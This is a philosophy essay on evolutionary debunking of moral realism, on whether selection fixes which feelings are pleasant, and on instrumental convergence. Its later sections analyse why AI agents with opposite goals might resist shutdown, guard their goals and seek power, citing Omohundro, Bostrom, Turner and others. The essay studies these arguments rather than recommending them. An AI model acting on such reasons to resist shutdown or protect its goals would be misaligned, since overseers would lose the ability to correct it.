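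In Koon's own thought experiment, a population's odd values did evolve naturally. The Transarcturians are aliens with science, universities and philosophy much like ours, who believe they must never enter certain large forests. When asked why, they say that the forests are forbidden. Visitors from Earth work out that the ground there once held radioactive thorium, which has since decayed into lead. The radiation caused mutations in the aliens' eggs and sperm without harming the aliens themselves, so selection favoured genes for staying away. Koon thinks that once the aliens hear this, they should stop believing that the forests are forbidden, at least if they take that to be an independent truth.

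A Transarcturian could also give a third-factor reply. She could argue that entering the forests is wrong, that selection made her people think so, and that selection therefore led them to the truth. Most people will find this argument hopeless. A realist who relies on the premise that survival is good has to say why it deserves more trust than hers. The natural answer is that survival is obviously good and that there is obviously nothing wrong with walking into those forests, but the Transarcturian finds her own premise just as obvious.

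### Circularity

Koon thinks all third-factor replies beg the question. He argues that when we have evidence that one of our ways of forming beliefs is unreliable, we must judge its reliability without using the beliefs it produced. He calls this the independence requirement and illustrates it with Alex, whose colleague says she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. Alex later sees three geese in a field, but he can't use that to settle whether he is hallucinating. Koon thinks a realist who defends moral intuition with the premise that survival is good makes much the same mistake, because moral intuition is what makes the premise plausible.

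Realists can answer that every defence of a basic way of forming beliefs relies at some point on that way of forming beliefs. For example, nobody can check all their senses without using one of them. If circularity undermines the defence of moral judgement, it should also undermine the defence of the senses.

Koon accepts that we can't confirm that our senses are reliable without relying on them, but says we don't need to. His principle requires us to give up beliefs only when independent evidence suggests, on balance, that their source is unreliable. We have no such evidence against eyesight, and evolution gives us reason to trust it, since an animal needs to know where food and predators are. According to most accounts, however, moral judgement evolved to help people cooperate, not to detect independent moral truths.

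We can trust an ability that selection did not shape for accuracy if its results pass an independent check. Reading is too recent for selection to have shaped it much, but you can test it by writing a message, asking a friend to read it aloud and hearing whether the words match. Koon thinks moral judgement has no comparable outside check.

The philosopher Katia Vavova objects that we can't tell whether useful moral beliefs differ from true ones without assuming something about which ones are true. Koon responds with the case of Pete, who is given a box that clicks and told that it detects "morphic resonance fields". Pete then learns that the manufacturer built the box as a metronome. Koon says Pete should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he knows nothing about the fields, because things made for one job are useless for most others.

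The example is persuasive about Pete because he has seen many devices and knows how rarely one happens to do the work of another. We have no such experience of checking faculties that evolved for cooperation against the moral truth. Koon calls the independence requirement the least secure part of his argument, and notes that Thomas Kelly's rival theory of evidence does not require it.

A realist who rejects the requirement may count the intuition that survival is good as evidence. The herd philosopher may then count the opposite intuition as evidence, and each may be reasonable even though one of them is wrong. This position is consistent, but the realist's confidence now comes from the intuition itself. The survival of creatures with this intuition adds no support, since the herd survived too.

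*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* also argues that third-factor replies work only if externalism about defeaters is true. This is roughly the view that whether a doubt undermines a belief can depend on facts outside the believer's perspective. Even on that view, the paper argues, moral realism does not meet the conditions for a successful reply.

Another difficulty concerns the linking premise itself. A third factor is supposed to explain both a fact and our belief in it. That may work for a derived moral fact, such as the goodness of a particular meal, which the goodness of survival could help to explain. But realists often hold that their most basic principles have no deeper explanation, and if so, no third factor explains them. If we should give up any belief unless we can think that we hold it because of the fact itself or something that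 also explains the fact, we would have to give up the basic principles and everything that rests on them. A realist would have to reject that condition, perhaps by arguing that it would also require us to give up our belief in the basic truths of arithmetic.

Debunkers also have a circularity problem, because their arguments use principles about evidence, and our sense of what counts as good evidence presumably evolved too. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, responds with the example of Eric, who has just formed several moral opinions when he learns that someone has given him a drug that distorts all reasoning about what one ought to do or believe. Eric therefore can't fully trust his conclusion that he should drop the opinions, but that is hardly a reason to keep them. Koon adds that the problem mainly affects people who are realists about evidence, which most debunkers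 are not.

### Pain

Many people would say that pain is bad, and that no theory of where this belief came from could make them doubt it. Street regards this as one of the strongest temptations towards realism, so she takes the case most favourable to realism, the claim that a person's own pain gives that person a reason to stop it.

The argument depends on what pain is. After surgery or medication, some patients report that they still have the same sensation but that it no longer bothers them. Street argues that the realist faces a problem whether or not this sensation still counts as pain.

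If the answer is yes, a sensation can be pain even when the person who has it doesn't mind it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. The realist must say that the patient still has a reason to stop the sensation. Street finds this implausible. The patient has reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but losing a sensation he likes is a small drawback of healing. The original dilemma also returns, because animals that enjoyed the feeling of their bones breaking would have left few descendants, so evolution easily explains why creatures came to treat such sensations as bad.

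If a sensation counts as pain only when the person having it is inclined to take it as something to stop, then its badness depends on that person's attitude. This conflicts with realism about value, which holds that some truths about value don't depend on our attitudes.

Skarsaune replies that Street's phrase "taking it to be bad" covers four things: disliking a sensation, feeling pushed to stop it, believing there is a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Dislike is plausibly part of being in pain. Beliefs about reasons or badness can't be part of it, because animals without concepts also feel pain. The well-known realists Thomas Nagel and Parfit both connect pain with dislike or aversion but still regard its badness as objective. Skarsaune therefore defines realism as the view that truths about value don't depend on our beliefs and judgements. On this definition, someone in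 pain who judges that it isn't bad is mistaken, with rare exceptions.

He is right that a definition of realism that leaves out Nagel and Parfit is too narrow. His reply shows that realists can consistently say pain is bad. It gives no new reason to believe that pain is bad, though perhaps nobody needs one.

Skarsaune and Street differ less about actual people than this suggests. Skarsaune holds that someone who hates being burned but judges burns to be good for her is mistaken. Street would probably agree, because the woman's dislike is one of her attitudes and conflicts with her judgement. If pain requires dislike, someone who likes the sensation is not in pain, so neither philosopher has to call it bad for him. They disagree about a person who hates the sensation, has thought everything through consistently, and still sees no reason to avoid it.

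Little of this applies to other people's pain. An agent that prefers misery to comfort for everyone else may still take great care to avoid its own misery. Even a proof that my pain is bad for me would not show that such an agent has a reason to spare me that pain.

### What constructivists conclude

Street's alternative is constructivism, the view that truths about a person's reasons depend on which of that person's value judgements would survive full scrutiny in the light of the others. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. On this view, selection, culture and much else gave people their starting attitudes, and whatever survives that scrutiny is valuable for them. It is then no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that evolution would lead us to think so.

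People can still be wrong about value on this view. Someone may think that a stranger's pain matters less because the stranger belongs to another group, and find on reflection that this conflicts with nearly everything else they believe. The tendency to favour one's own group has survived selection very well. So even for a constructivist, a value that has survived selection is correct only if it also survives the person's own scrutiny.

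In later work Street discussed imaginary people whose strange values survive scrutiny, and called them "ideally coherent eccentrics". They know all the relevant facts, make no errors of logic and have no conflicts among their values. One is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Another, which she takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula whose aim is to make other people suffer. Realists use such cases against constructivism, because it seems obvious that Caligula has a reason to stop. Street accepts that he has no such reason if he really is coherent.

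An agent with −U would be a good candidate for the list, since reversing a consistent set of preferences leaves it consistent. A real Caligula would be a much worse candidate, because he would probably have friends, fears and a wish for approval that pull against his cruelty. The conclusion is still hard to accept, but it doesn't oblige anyone to put up with him. His victims' own values give them every reason to stop him.

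One might try to avoid this result by taking "good" to refer to whatever our actual attitudes pick out. Survival would then still have been good even if we had evolved to hate it. Street points out that creatures with other attitudes could fix the meaning of their own word in the same way. If we said that survival was good and they said it was not, we would mean different things by "good", and neither side would be mistaken.

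Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, discusses a similar case, though in a debate about realism rather than selection. The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested that two groups with different basic distinctions may still disagree about whose distinction is more natural. Clarke-Doane compares them to two communities of inquirers who start from different basic terms. He accepts the comparison only up to a point, because he thinks conclusions about what is good or what we should do differ from scientific ones. For example, two vocabularies can both correctly describe the drop at the edge of a cliff, but a creature cannot both stay at the top and run off.

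Those who give up realism have options other than constructivism. Koon (2021) suggests that morality may be an innate illusion that selection favoured because it helped our ancestors to cooperate. If so, neither the usual values nor the inverted ones are correct in the sense realists meant.

### Debunking and the values of AI systems

AI developers have to decide which values their systems should act on, and Dale and Saad argue that they can't do this properly while ignoring debunking arguments. If all our values are deeply mistaken and we have no way to correct them, we can't make a reasonable guess about what to aim for. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, does not avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

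More modest debunking arguments would not undermine most values. Philosophers have used them against particular views, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or the belief that humans matter more than other animals because they are human. If an argument against the second belief succeeded, it could change how much weight an AI should give to animals.

Constructivism may not protect developers from the problem because, as Dale and Saad point out, evolution may also have influenced whether people find constructivism convincing. Koon (2024) considers a similar objection and doubts it, because nobody knows which evolved tendencies, if any, lead people to the theory. Dale and Saad also note that facts about evolution could matter even if constructivism is true. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief on learning where it came from. For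 a constructivist, evidence about the belief's origin is then evidence that it is false.

An AI might also come across these arguments and change its own values. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the topic from its training data, because a capable system could work the arguments out for itself or find them online. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since a system that distrusts values because of their causes might also distrust its own, which people deliberately shaped.

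They conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous system safe. Adopting the opposite values would be an especially bad response, since an argument that removes our grounds for ranking comfort above misery provides no grounds for reversing that ranking.

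Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree. They sketch a test with three copies of GPT-4, one trained to respond as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The testers would give them invented evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected with any moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. If action required a unanimous vote, a single vote against would save the person. The design relies on doing nothing usually being the safer mistake, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that this is not true of a car on a motorway.

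## Whether selection also fixes which states feel good

In defending realism, Skarsaune assumes that evolution led people to enjoy nourishing food. Selection made animals seek food and avoid injury, but it acts only on behaviour. We can at least imagine an animal that eats well and is in agony at every meal. Whether selection rules out such an animal depends on how feelings are connected to behaviour.

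### James's argument

In the late nineteenth century several scientists held that feelings cause nothing, a view philosophers now call epiphenomenalism. The biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine, which the engine produces but which does not affect its machinery. On this view, a burn causes a brain state that makes the arm pull back and also produces pain as a side effect.

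James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, objected that epiphenomenalism does not explain why harmful things such as hunger, suffocation, burns and poisoning feel bad, while beneficial ones such as eating, resting and having unbroken bones feel good. Spencer had explained the match by natural selection, but James pointed out that this works only if feelings affect behaviour. An animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to put its head under water would live for "four or five minutes". If its enjoyment had no effect on its behaviour, it would come up for air like any other animal and be just as likely to survive. James saw no reason, in that case, why burning should not feel delightful and breathing agonising.

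Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Harmful things mostly feel bad, and beneficial things mostly feel good.
2. If feelings have no effect on behaviour, nothing explains this match.
3. If feelings do affect behaviour, natural selection explains it, because animals that enjoyed harmful things would seek them out and die.
4. So the hypothesis that feelings have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

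James knew of exceptions to step 1, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they all concerned experiences that are either not vital or not universal. He quoted the physiologist Fick, who said that if every river ran with alcohol, people would by now either be born hating it or be able to drink it safely.

Epiphenomenalists usually attack step 2. Selection can spread a useless trait that comes along with a useful one, as men's nipples come along with women's. If the brain state that pulls the arm back also produces pain, selection for that state brings the pain with it. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, replies that James had considered by-products. James took the morbid fear of heights to be one, because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. The pains of injury, by contrast, form an elaborate pattern that hardly varies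 between people or cultures. Almost everyone, for example, finds passing a gallstone worse than having chapped lips. Biologists generally treat such complexity as a sign that selection shaped a trait directly.

But a by-product can be as regular as its cause. The sound of a heartbeat does nothing for the body, yet everyone's heart makes it, and it closely follows the heart's work. Pains could follow the brain's avoidance signals in the same way, provided some law of nature attaches bad feelings to those signals. James can fairly ask why the law doesn't attach good feelings instead, but a similar question applies to his own view.

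### Swapping the feelings and the laws

If feelings affect behaviour, something must determine which behaviour each feeling produces. In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014), Corabi claims to refute the evolutionary argument decisively. Robinson credits him with the point that James's explanation assumes that pleasure attracts and pain repels. If the laws connecting feelings with behaviour could have been different, we can reverse them along with the feelings.

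| Case | Stimulus | Feeling | Behaviour | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary animal | Fire | Pain | Moves away | Lives |
| Ordinary animal | Food | Pleasure | Eats | Lives |
| Feelings reversed | Fire | Pleasure | Stays | Dies |
| Feelings reversed | Food | Pain | Refuses it | Dies |
| Feelings and laws reversed | Fire | Pleasure | Moves away | Lives |
| Feelings and laws reversed | Food | Pain | Eats | Lives |

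We can write this with two signs. Let f be +1 if beneficial things feel good and harmful things feel bad, and −1 if it is the other way round. Let k be +1 if pleasure attracts and pain repels, and −1 if pleasure repels and pain attracts. The animal's conduct is then

c = f × k

where +1 means that it seeks what is good for it and avoids what is bad. Selection favours c = +1, which an animal can have with two plus signs or two minus signs. The mouse that wanted to die but thought eating was fatal survived in much the same way, because its two reversals cancelled out.

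The doubly reversed animal behaves exactly like the ordinary one. If it could talk, it would say that fire hurts, because speech is behaviour too. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* concludes that evolutionary explanations of consciousness assume that we are not reversed in this way and so can't explain why we aren't.

Selection still affects feelings within each world. Suppose pain attracts every animal, and some animals feel pain in a fire while others feel pleasure. The ones in pain stay and burn, so pleasure in fire spreads. With the usual laws, the same process spreads pain in fire. Selection can make f fit k, but it can't determine k, because selection needs variation and a law of nature is the same for every animal.

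This weakens James's case against epiphenomenalism. His side has to add that pain causes avoidance in particular, and epiphenomenalists have to add that the brain states that cause avoidance also cause pain. Each view predicts the match only with its addition. Robinson still thinks James's argument is formidable, because epiphenomenalists must either explain the match or show that their rivals can't. They can use the double reversal to show the latter.

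### Does pain repel by its nature?

One reply is that k could not have been −1. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, argues that pain makes creatures try to avoid it simply because of how it feels, and that pleasure attracts them for the same reason. She calls this the phenomenal powers view, where "phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like. If she is right, the cases in the last two rows of the table are impossible, and selection can fix which states feel good, as James thought.

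Mørch's main example is Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and grew up without hearing that people avoid it. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once, from this single experience, that anyone who felt the same pain would try to make it stop unless they had another motive. By contrast, nobody could tell from a first look at a billiard ball what it will do when another one hits it.

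Mørch accepts that we can imagine pain with no effects, or with an odd effect that some outside law attaches to it. But she can't imagine pain attracting someone because of how it feels. So the example shows what pain would do if it acted through its feel, and we need a further reason to think that it does. Her reason is that this single principle explains the whole match, whereas the other views need a separate, unexplained law for each feeling.

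Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, doubts that we can judge Maya's case fairly, because we have associated pain with injury all our lives. He also offers himself as a counterexample. He often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, and he stops liking it only when he is about to do damage. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Powers*, says that masochists seek pain for a pleasure that accompanies it, but Zietsch reports no separate pleasure. He adds that if she answered that a sensation he likes isn't pain, her view would be true by definition and explain nothing.

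She has a better answer. People with pain asymbolia, like the patients Street describes, recognise pain but don't mind it, and Mørch thinks they lack one felt part of ordinary pain, its unpleasantness. Other patients seem to feel the unpleasantness without any sensation they can describe. If people can recognise unpleasantness apart from what they do about it, then Zietsch's cheek-biting may lack that quality, and the view is not true by definition. We can't tell from Zietsch's report alone whether such a quality exists.

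A more serious difficulty for our question is that, on Mørch's view, pain guarantees only that a creature will try to avoid it. Suppose fire feels pleasant to an animal, so it tries to stay in the fire, but its body always does the opposite of what it tries to do. The animal walks out and survives because the two reversals cancel out, as before, except that the second is now between trying and moving.

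Mørch suggests that selection may favour creatures whose efforts succeed, or that we could treat success as a background condition. But selection favours successful efforts only in creatures that try to do what is good for them. In creatures that enjoyed fire, it would favour efforts that had the opposite effect from the one intended. Mørch therefore has to assume success as a background condition, because selection doesn't explain it. The assumption is modest, since an animal whose every effort had the opposite effect is implausible.

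### Pain as a physical state or a function

Physicalists, who think everything is physical, can say there is no law to reverse. If pain just is whatever makes a creature avoid harm, nobody could separate the two, any more than they could separate water from H₂O.

This is easiest for analytic functionalists, who think that producing avoidance is part of what "pain" means. For them, the doubly reversed animal is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Mørch objects that most people use "pain" to mean something that feels a certain way, and that if the functionalists were right, the match between pain and harm would never have seemed puzzling.

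Most physicalists today regard the identity as something for science to discover, so the answer depends on what pain turns out to be. Suppose pain is one pattern of brain activity and pleasure is another. Robinson points out that if the rest of the brain had been arranged differently, the pleasure pattern could have triggered withdrawal and the pain pattern could have triggered approach. Animals with that arrangement would do well by approaching what felt unpleasant. If pain is instead the function of producing avoidance, this can't happen, because whatever produces avoidance under the new arrangement counts as pain.

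Robinson also objects that we can't know such identities before doing any research. Pain might have turned out to be a state that makes animals approach things, so physicalism alone does not predict that pain goes with avoidance.

He is right about prediction, but our question is whether selection fixes which states feel bad. If pain is the function of producing avoidance, then selection for avoidance is selection for pain, and no creature could have pain that functions to produce approach instead. This holds even though we had to discover that pain is that function. A physicalist can therefore hold that selection fixes which states feel bad without being able to explain why pain is that function and not another. Many physicalists think that identities need no explanation, since nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens.

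### Learning which sensations are bad

Zietsch thinks that sensations are neither good nor bad to begin with. An animal that repeatedly sees a red light just before an electric shock learns to avoid the light, and Zietsch proposes that people learn about their own sensations in the same way. We avoid injury by instinct, and because injury regularly comes with a certain sensation, we learn to treat that sensation as bad. On this view, the sensation's unpleasantness is just our interpretation of it as bad.

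A baby might therefore have the sensation you get from a burn whenever it drinks milk, and the sensation you get from milk whenever it is burned. It would learn to like the first sensation and dislike the second. The two sensations would have changed places, but milk would still be pleasant and burns unpleasant.

The theory also explains why colours are mostly neutral, since no colour reliably accompanies harm or benefit. It fits the way a sensation's unpleasantness varies with its setting. Zietsch suggests pressing a fingernail into your palm until it hurts slightly, then imagining the same sensation in your eyeball, with no explanation for it. Most people would find the second much worse.

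Zietsch's account requires sensations to affect learning, so it is incompatible with epiphenomenalism. Selection still plays a part, because it determined what we avoid by instinct, and the learning starts from those instincts.

The hard part is explaining why interpreting a sensation as bad makes it feel bad. Zietsch says the interpretation is not itself conscious but changes the experience as a whole, so we can ask why it makes the experience worse rather than better. If he answers that unpleasantness is nothing more than this interpretation, he rules out the reversal in much the same way as the functionalists did, and anyone who thinks agony has an awful quality of its own will object to both accounts.

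### Psychophysical harmony

Cutter and Crummett go further in *Psychophysical Harmony*, arguing that the fortunate fit between experiences and the physical states that go with them is evidence for God. One example of this fit, which they call psychophysical harmony, is that pain gives us a reason to avoid it and we do avoid it. They argue that God would have a reason to create such harmony, whereas undesigned laws could easily have produced creatures that fled from pleasure and happily hurt the people they loved.

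They reason by multiplying the initial odds on a hypothesis by how many times more likely it makes the evidence. They suppose, for example, that God is at first a tenth as probable as no God, and that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists. The new odds are 1/10 × 50 = 5, or five to one in favour of God.

The figure of 50, which they call very conservative, depends on how many ways the feelings could have gone wrong independently. Zietsch lists thirteen situations, such as starving, falling and having sex. If each was equally likely to feel pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, regardless of the others, the chance that all thirteen would match their effects on survival is 1 in 3¹³, or 1 in 1,594,323. But suppose one law gives everything we approach the same kind of feeling, and another does the same for everything we avoid. With three equally likely options for each law, the chance of a match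 is 1 in 9. A match could then be at most nine times as likely given God as by chance, so the odds of God's existence would rise from 1/10 to at most 9/10, still slightly against. Cutter and Crummett also count other kinds of harmony. For example, the brain state that makes you cup your hands for a ball comes with an experience of something round. These may make the total harmony much less likely by chance, but they don't affect whether pleasure and pain could have been swapped.

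The philosopher Adam Pautz objects that we might as well believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much of it there is, or one who loves suffering. Cutter and Crummett answer that a God who cares only about cheese is arbitrary, whereas an all-knowing God would know that there is reason to create good things and act on it. They can also use the double reversal against the suffering-loving God, who could have made every meal agony without endangering anyone's survival.

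The existence of many universes with different laws wouldn't explain why our feelings aren't reversed. Nobody can observe a universe in which life is impossible, but creatures with reversed feelings would be alive to observe theirs. Cutter and Crummett accept that their argument may fail for someone who is almost certain that feelings are physical, because then not even God could make pain something other than what it is. The argument would also be much weaker for pleasure and pain if Mørch were right that pain can only repel.

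### What selection needs

Selection can favour ordinary feelings over reversed ones only if feelings affect behaviour, or are identical with something that does, and something other than selection ensures that pleasure attracts and pain repels. Mørch's view meets both conditions if we add that creatures' efforts usually succeed. The view that pain is the function of producing avoidance also meets them, as does Zietsch's theory if unpleasantness is only a learned interpretation. If a law links feelings to behaviour and that law could have been reversed, selection only favours whichever feelings lead to useful behaviour under the actual law.

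Street's cliff-runner still dies, whether the fall feels wonderful or terrible. Skarsaune's third-factor reply is more vulnerable to the reversal, because it depends on nourishing food being pleasant. In a doubly reversed world, people would eat just as eagerly and would presumably call eating good, even though every mouthful hurt. If pain is bad, many of their judgements about what is good for them would be false, and natural selection would never correct them.

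## Why a goal and its negation usually call for the same means

An animal with reversed feelings can still do well if a second reversal cancels the first, but an agent that plans can do well with a reversed goal alone, provided it sees how staying alive will help it reach that goal. Street's cliff-runner died because it found danger attractive in itself. An agent that wants something else, however strange, has a reason to avoid cliffs, because a fall could kill it before it gets what it wants.

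### Paperclips, for and against

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and guard their utility functions against change. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

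Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. People fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to, and an AI could similarly preserve itself as a means to some other goal, without valuing its own survival.

The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. An AI with the opposite goal, as few paperclips as possible, has similar plans.

| Means | Maximiser's reason | Minimiser's reason |
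|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Nobody else would make as many | People would go on making them |
| Money | To build factories | To buy factories and close them |
| Intelligence | To design faster machines | To invent a replacement for paperclips |
| Keeping its goal | A minimiser in its place would destroy paperclips | A maximiser in its place would make them |

The last row resembles an example of Tarsney's, in which a powerful agent switches from maximising paperclips to minimising them and the world probably ends up with fewer. The two agents want the same money for opposite purposes, and each has reason to stop the other.

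Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival, since a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that it does not. If they are right, it would not be irrational for a paperclip maximiser to let someone reverse its goal, though fewer paperclips would result.

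The symmetry between the two agents isn't perfect, because the number of paperclips can't fall below zero but has no obvious upper limit. A minimiser that had destroyed every paperclip would have less left to do, but it might still want more resources. Bostrom points out that an agent with the goal of making only 32 paperclips could go on checking for ever that it had made them, if checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. The minimiser could likewise go on checking that no paperclips were left.

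### Why opposite agents can agree

In a single choice between two fixed outcomes, an agent with goal U and an agent with goal −U have opposite preferences unless both are indifferent. Gallow proves a related result in *Instrumental Divergence*. If two acts in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second.

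Staying in operation is different because it leads to further choices, and the two agents can make those choices differently. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and bring about any one of several outcomes. The agent with U compares shutdown with the best of these outcomes by its own standards. The agent with −U compares it with the outcome that U ranks worst. Both prefer to stay on exactly when

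min U < U(shutdown) < max U

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the outcomes the agent could bring about by staying on.

For example, suppose the world will contain a million paperclips if the AI shuts down, but if it stays on, it could bring the number to anything between a thousand and a billion. Both a maximiser and a minimiser would stay on, the first to reach a billion and the second to reach a thousand. But if the AI controls only a machine that makes paperclips, and cannot destroy any, the minimiser does best to shut down.

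Gallow's more general objection to Bostrom's thesis is that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An AI's reasons to resist shutdown likewise depend on what it would have to give up or risk by resisting.

Agents with U and −U may differ greatly in how much risk they will take to avoid shutdown. Suppose U runs from 0 to 1, shutdown is worth 0.9, and an agent that resists shutdown gets its favourite outcome if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails. The agent with U will resist only if its chance of success is above 90%. On the reversed scale shutdown is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent with −U will resist if its chance is above 10%. With a 50% chance, only the second agent resists, although both would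 stay on if they could do so safely.

Gallow also asks what an ideally rational agent would do if we picked its desires at random. He finds that it would be no more likely than not to promote its own survival, increase its intelligence, develop new technology or gain resources. He does find a bias towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He adds that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival, although the two may favour the same option in particular decisions.

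They overlap in the paperclip example, because an AI that shuts down has no later choices. His objection matters most where survival offers little choice. If the only alternative to shutdown is one fixed future, exactly one of U and −U ranks that future above shutdown, unless U values the two equally.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of keeping options open into a theorem. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total discounted reward.

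They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can get starting from s, and E averages over the possible reward functions. R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the agent can't influence, so the formula subtracts it. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

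Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in the same state forever, so its power there is the average reward, 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states to settle in, it will pick the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. With 100 states to choose from, its power would be 100/101, or about 0.99.

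In the theorem, optimal policies avoid shutdown for "most" reward functions in a special sense. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many of these permutations favour each course of action. Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can end up in shutdown, in room A or in room B, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent stays on in the other four.

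In the general version, one set of possible end states contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. At least as many permutations then favour ending in the larger set as in the smaller. One of the paper's examples is the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

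These results depend on foresight. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. Two actions that each lead to a single new state are then equally likely to be best, however many options each state leads to, provided that rewards are independent and follow the same distribution.

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite models, and they acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

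### What counting goals can tell us

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. We could then make dangerous AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems too easy, it is presumably because a sensible agent would care little about the differences between dream states, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

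He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents from permuted goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He thinks he could not easily have ended up with those numbers swapped, even with different parents and genes, and that neither could an AI with a reasonable ability to learn values, trained in a reasonable environment.

With only two outcomes, such a swap is an exact negation. Changing the signs of 1 and −100 gives −1 and 100, and subtracting 99 from both gives −100 and 1. Thorstad has a good argument that this negation is rare among people and may be rare among well-trained AI systems, but rare agents may survive as well as common ones. We can find out what Thorstad's opposite would do by applying the inequality above to that agent's values, without knowing how many other sets of values there are.

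He also objects that wanting some power is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and about the law. Negating a person's values does not preserve these scruples. If someone avoids robbing a bank because it would hurt the staff, a person with the opposite values would count the staff's suffering as a benefit. Both agree that money is useful, but they disagree about whether the robbery is a good way to get it.

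### Tarsney's results

Tarsney proves versions of these claims without assuming that an agent collects rewards step by step. His agents move through decision trees of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome. He assumes, as above, that swapping utilities between outcomes does not make a utility function more or less likely. He also assumes that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

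He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. An instrumental goal is weakly convergent if an agent with random final goals is at least as likely to choose it as to reject it, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it could bring about.

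| The agent has more power in situation X than in Y if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others too | Strict |
| Every lottery in Y is strictly inside the set that X offers | Absolute |
| The first condition holds after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
| The second condition holds after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

The traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam can illustrate absolute convergence. One travel agency sends customers to one of the three cities at random, and another lets them choose. The random trip is worth (0 + 3/4 + 1)/3 = 7/12 to the traveller, and a free choice is worth 1. For a traveller with the negated goal, 1 − U, the random trip is worth (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 5/12 and a free choice is also worth 1. Both travellers therefore choose the second agency, although one books Cardiff and the other Amsterdam.

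This result holds for each goal individually, as long as the agent is not indifferent to everything, so it covers exact negations. Results that depend on relabelling may not cover them. Turner and colleagues also average over permutations of this kind. A permutation can reverse a strict ranking by swapping the utilities of the best and worst outcomes, of the second best and second worst, and so on. But it only rearranges the utilities, while exact negation can change their values, as we saw with Bangkok. A result about most permutations of U therefore need not apply to −U.

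Tarsney applies the first two rows of the table to survival. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so death leaves it with only one lottery. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it every option that death does, and usually more. An agent with either U or −U would then have no reason to prefer death. Tarsney calls this an idealisation. It fails if an agent cares whether it exists, because then surviving and doing nothing is not the same outcome as dying.

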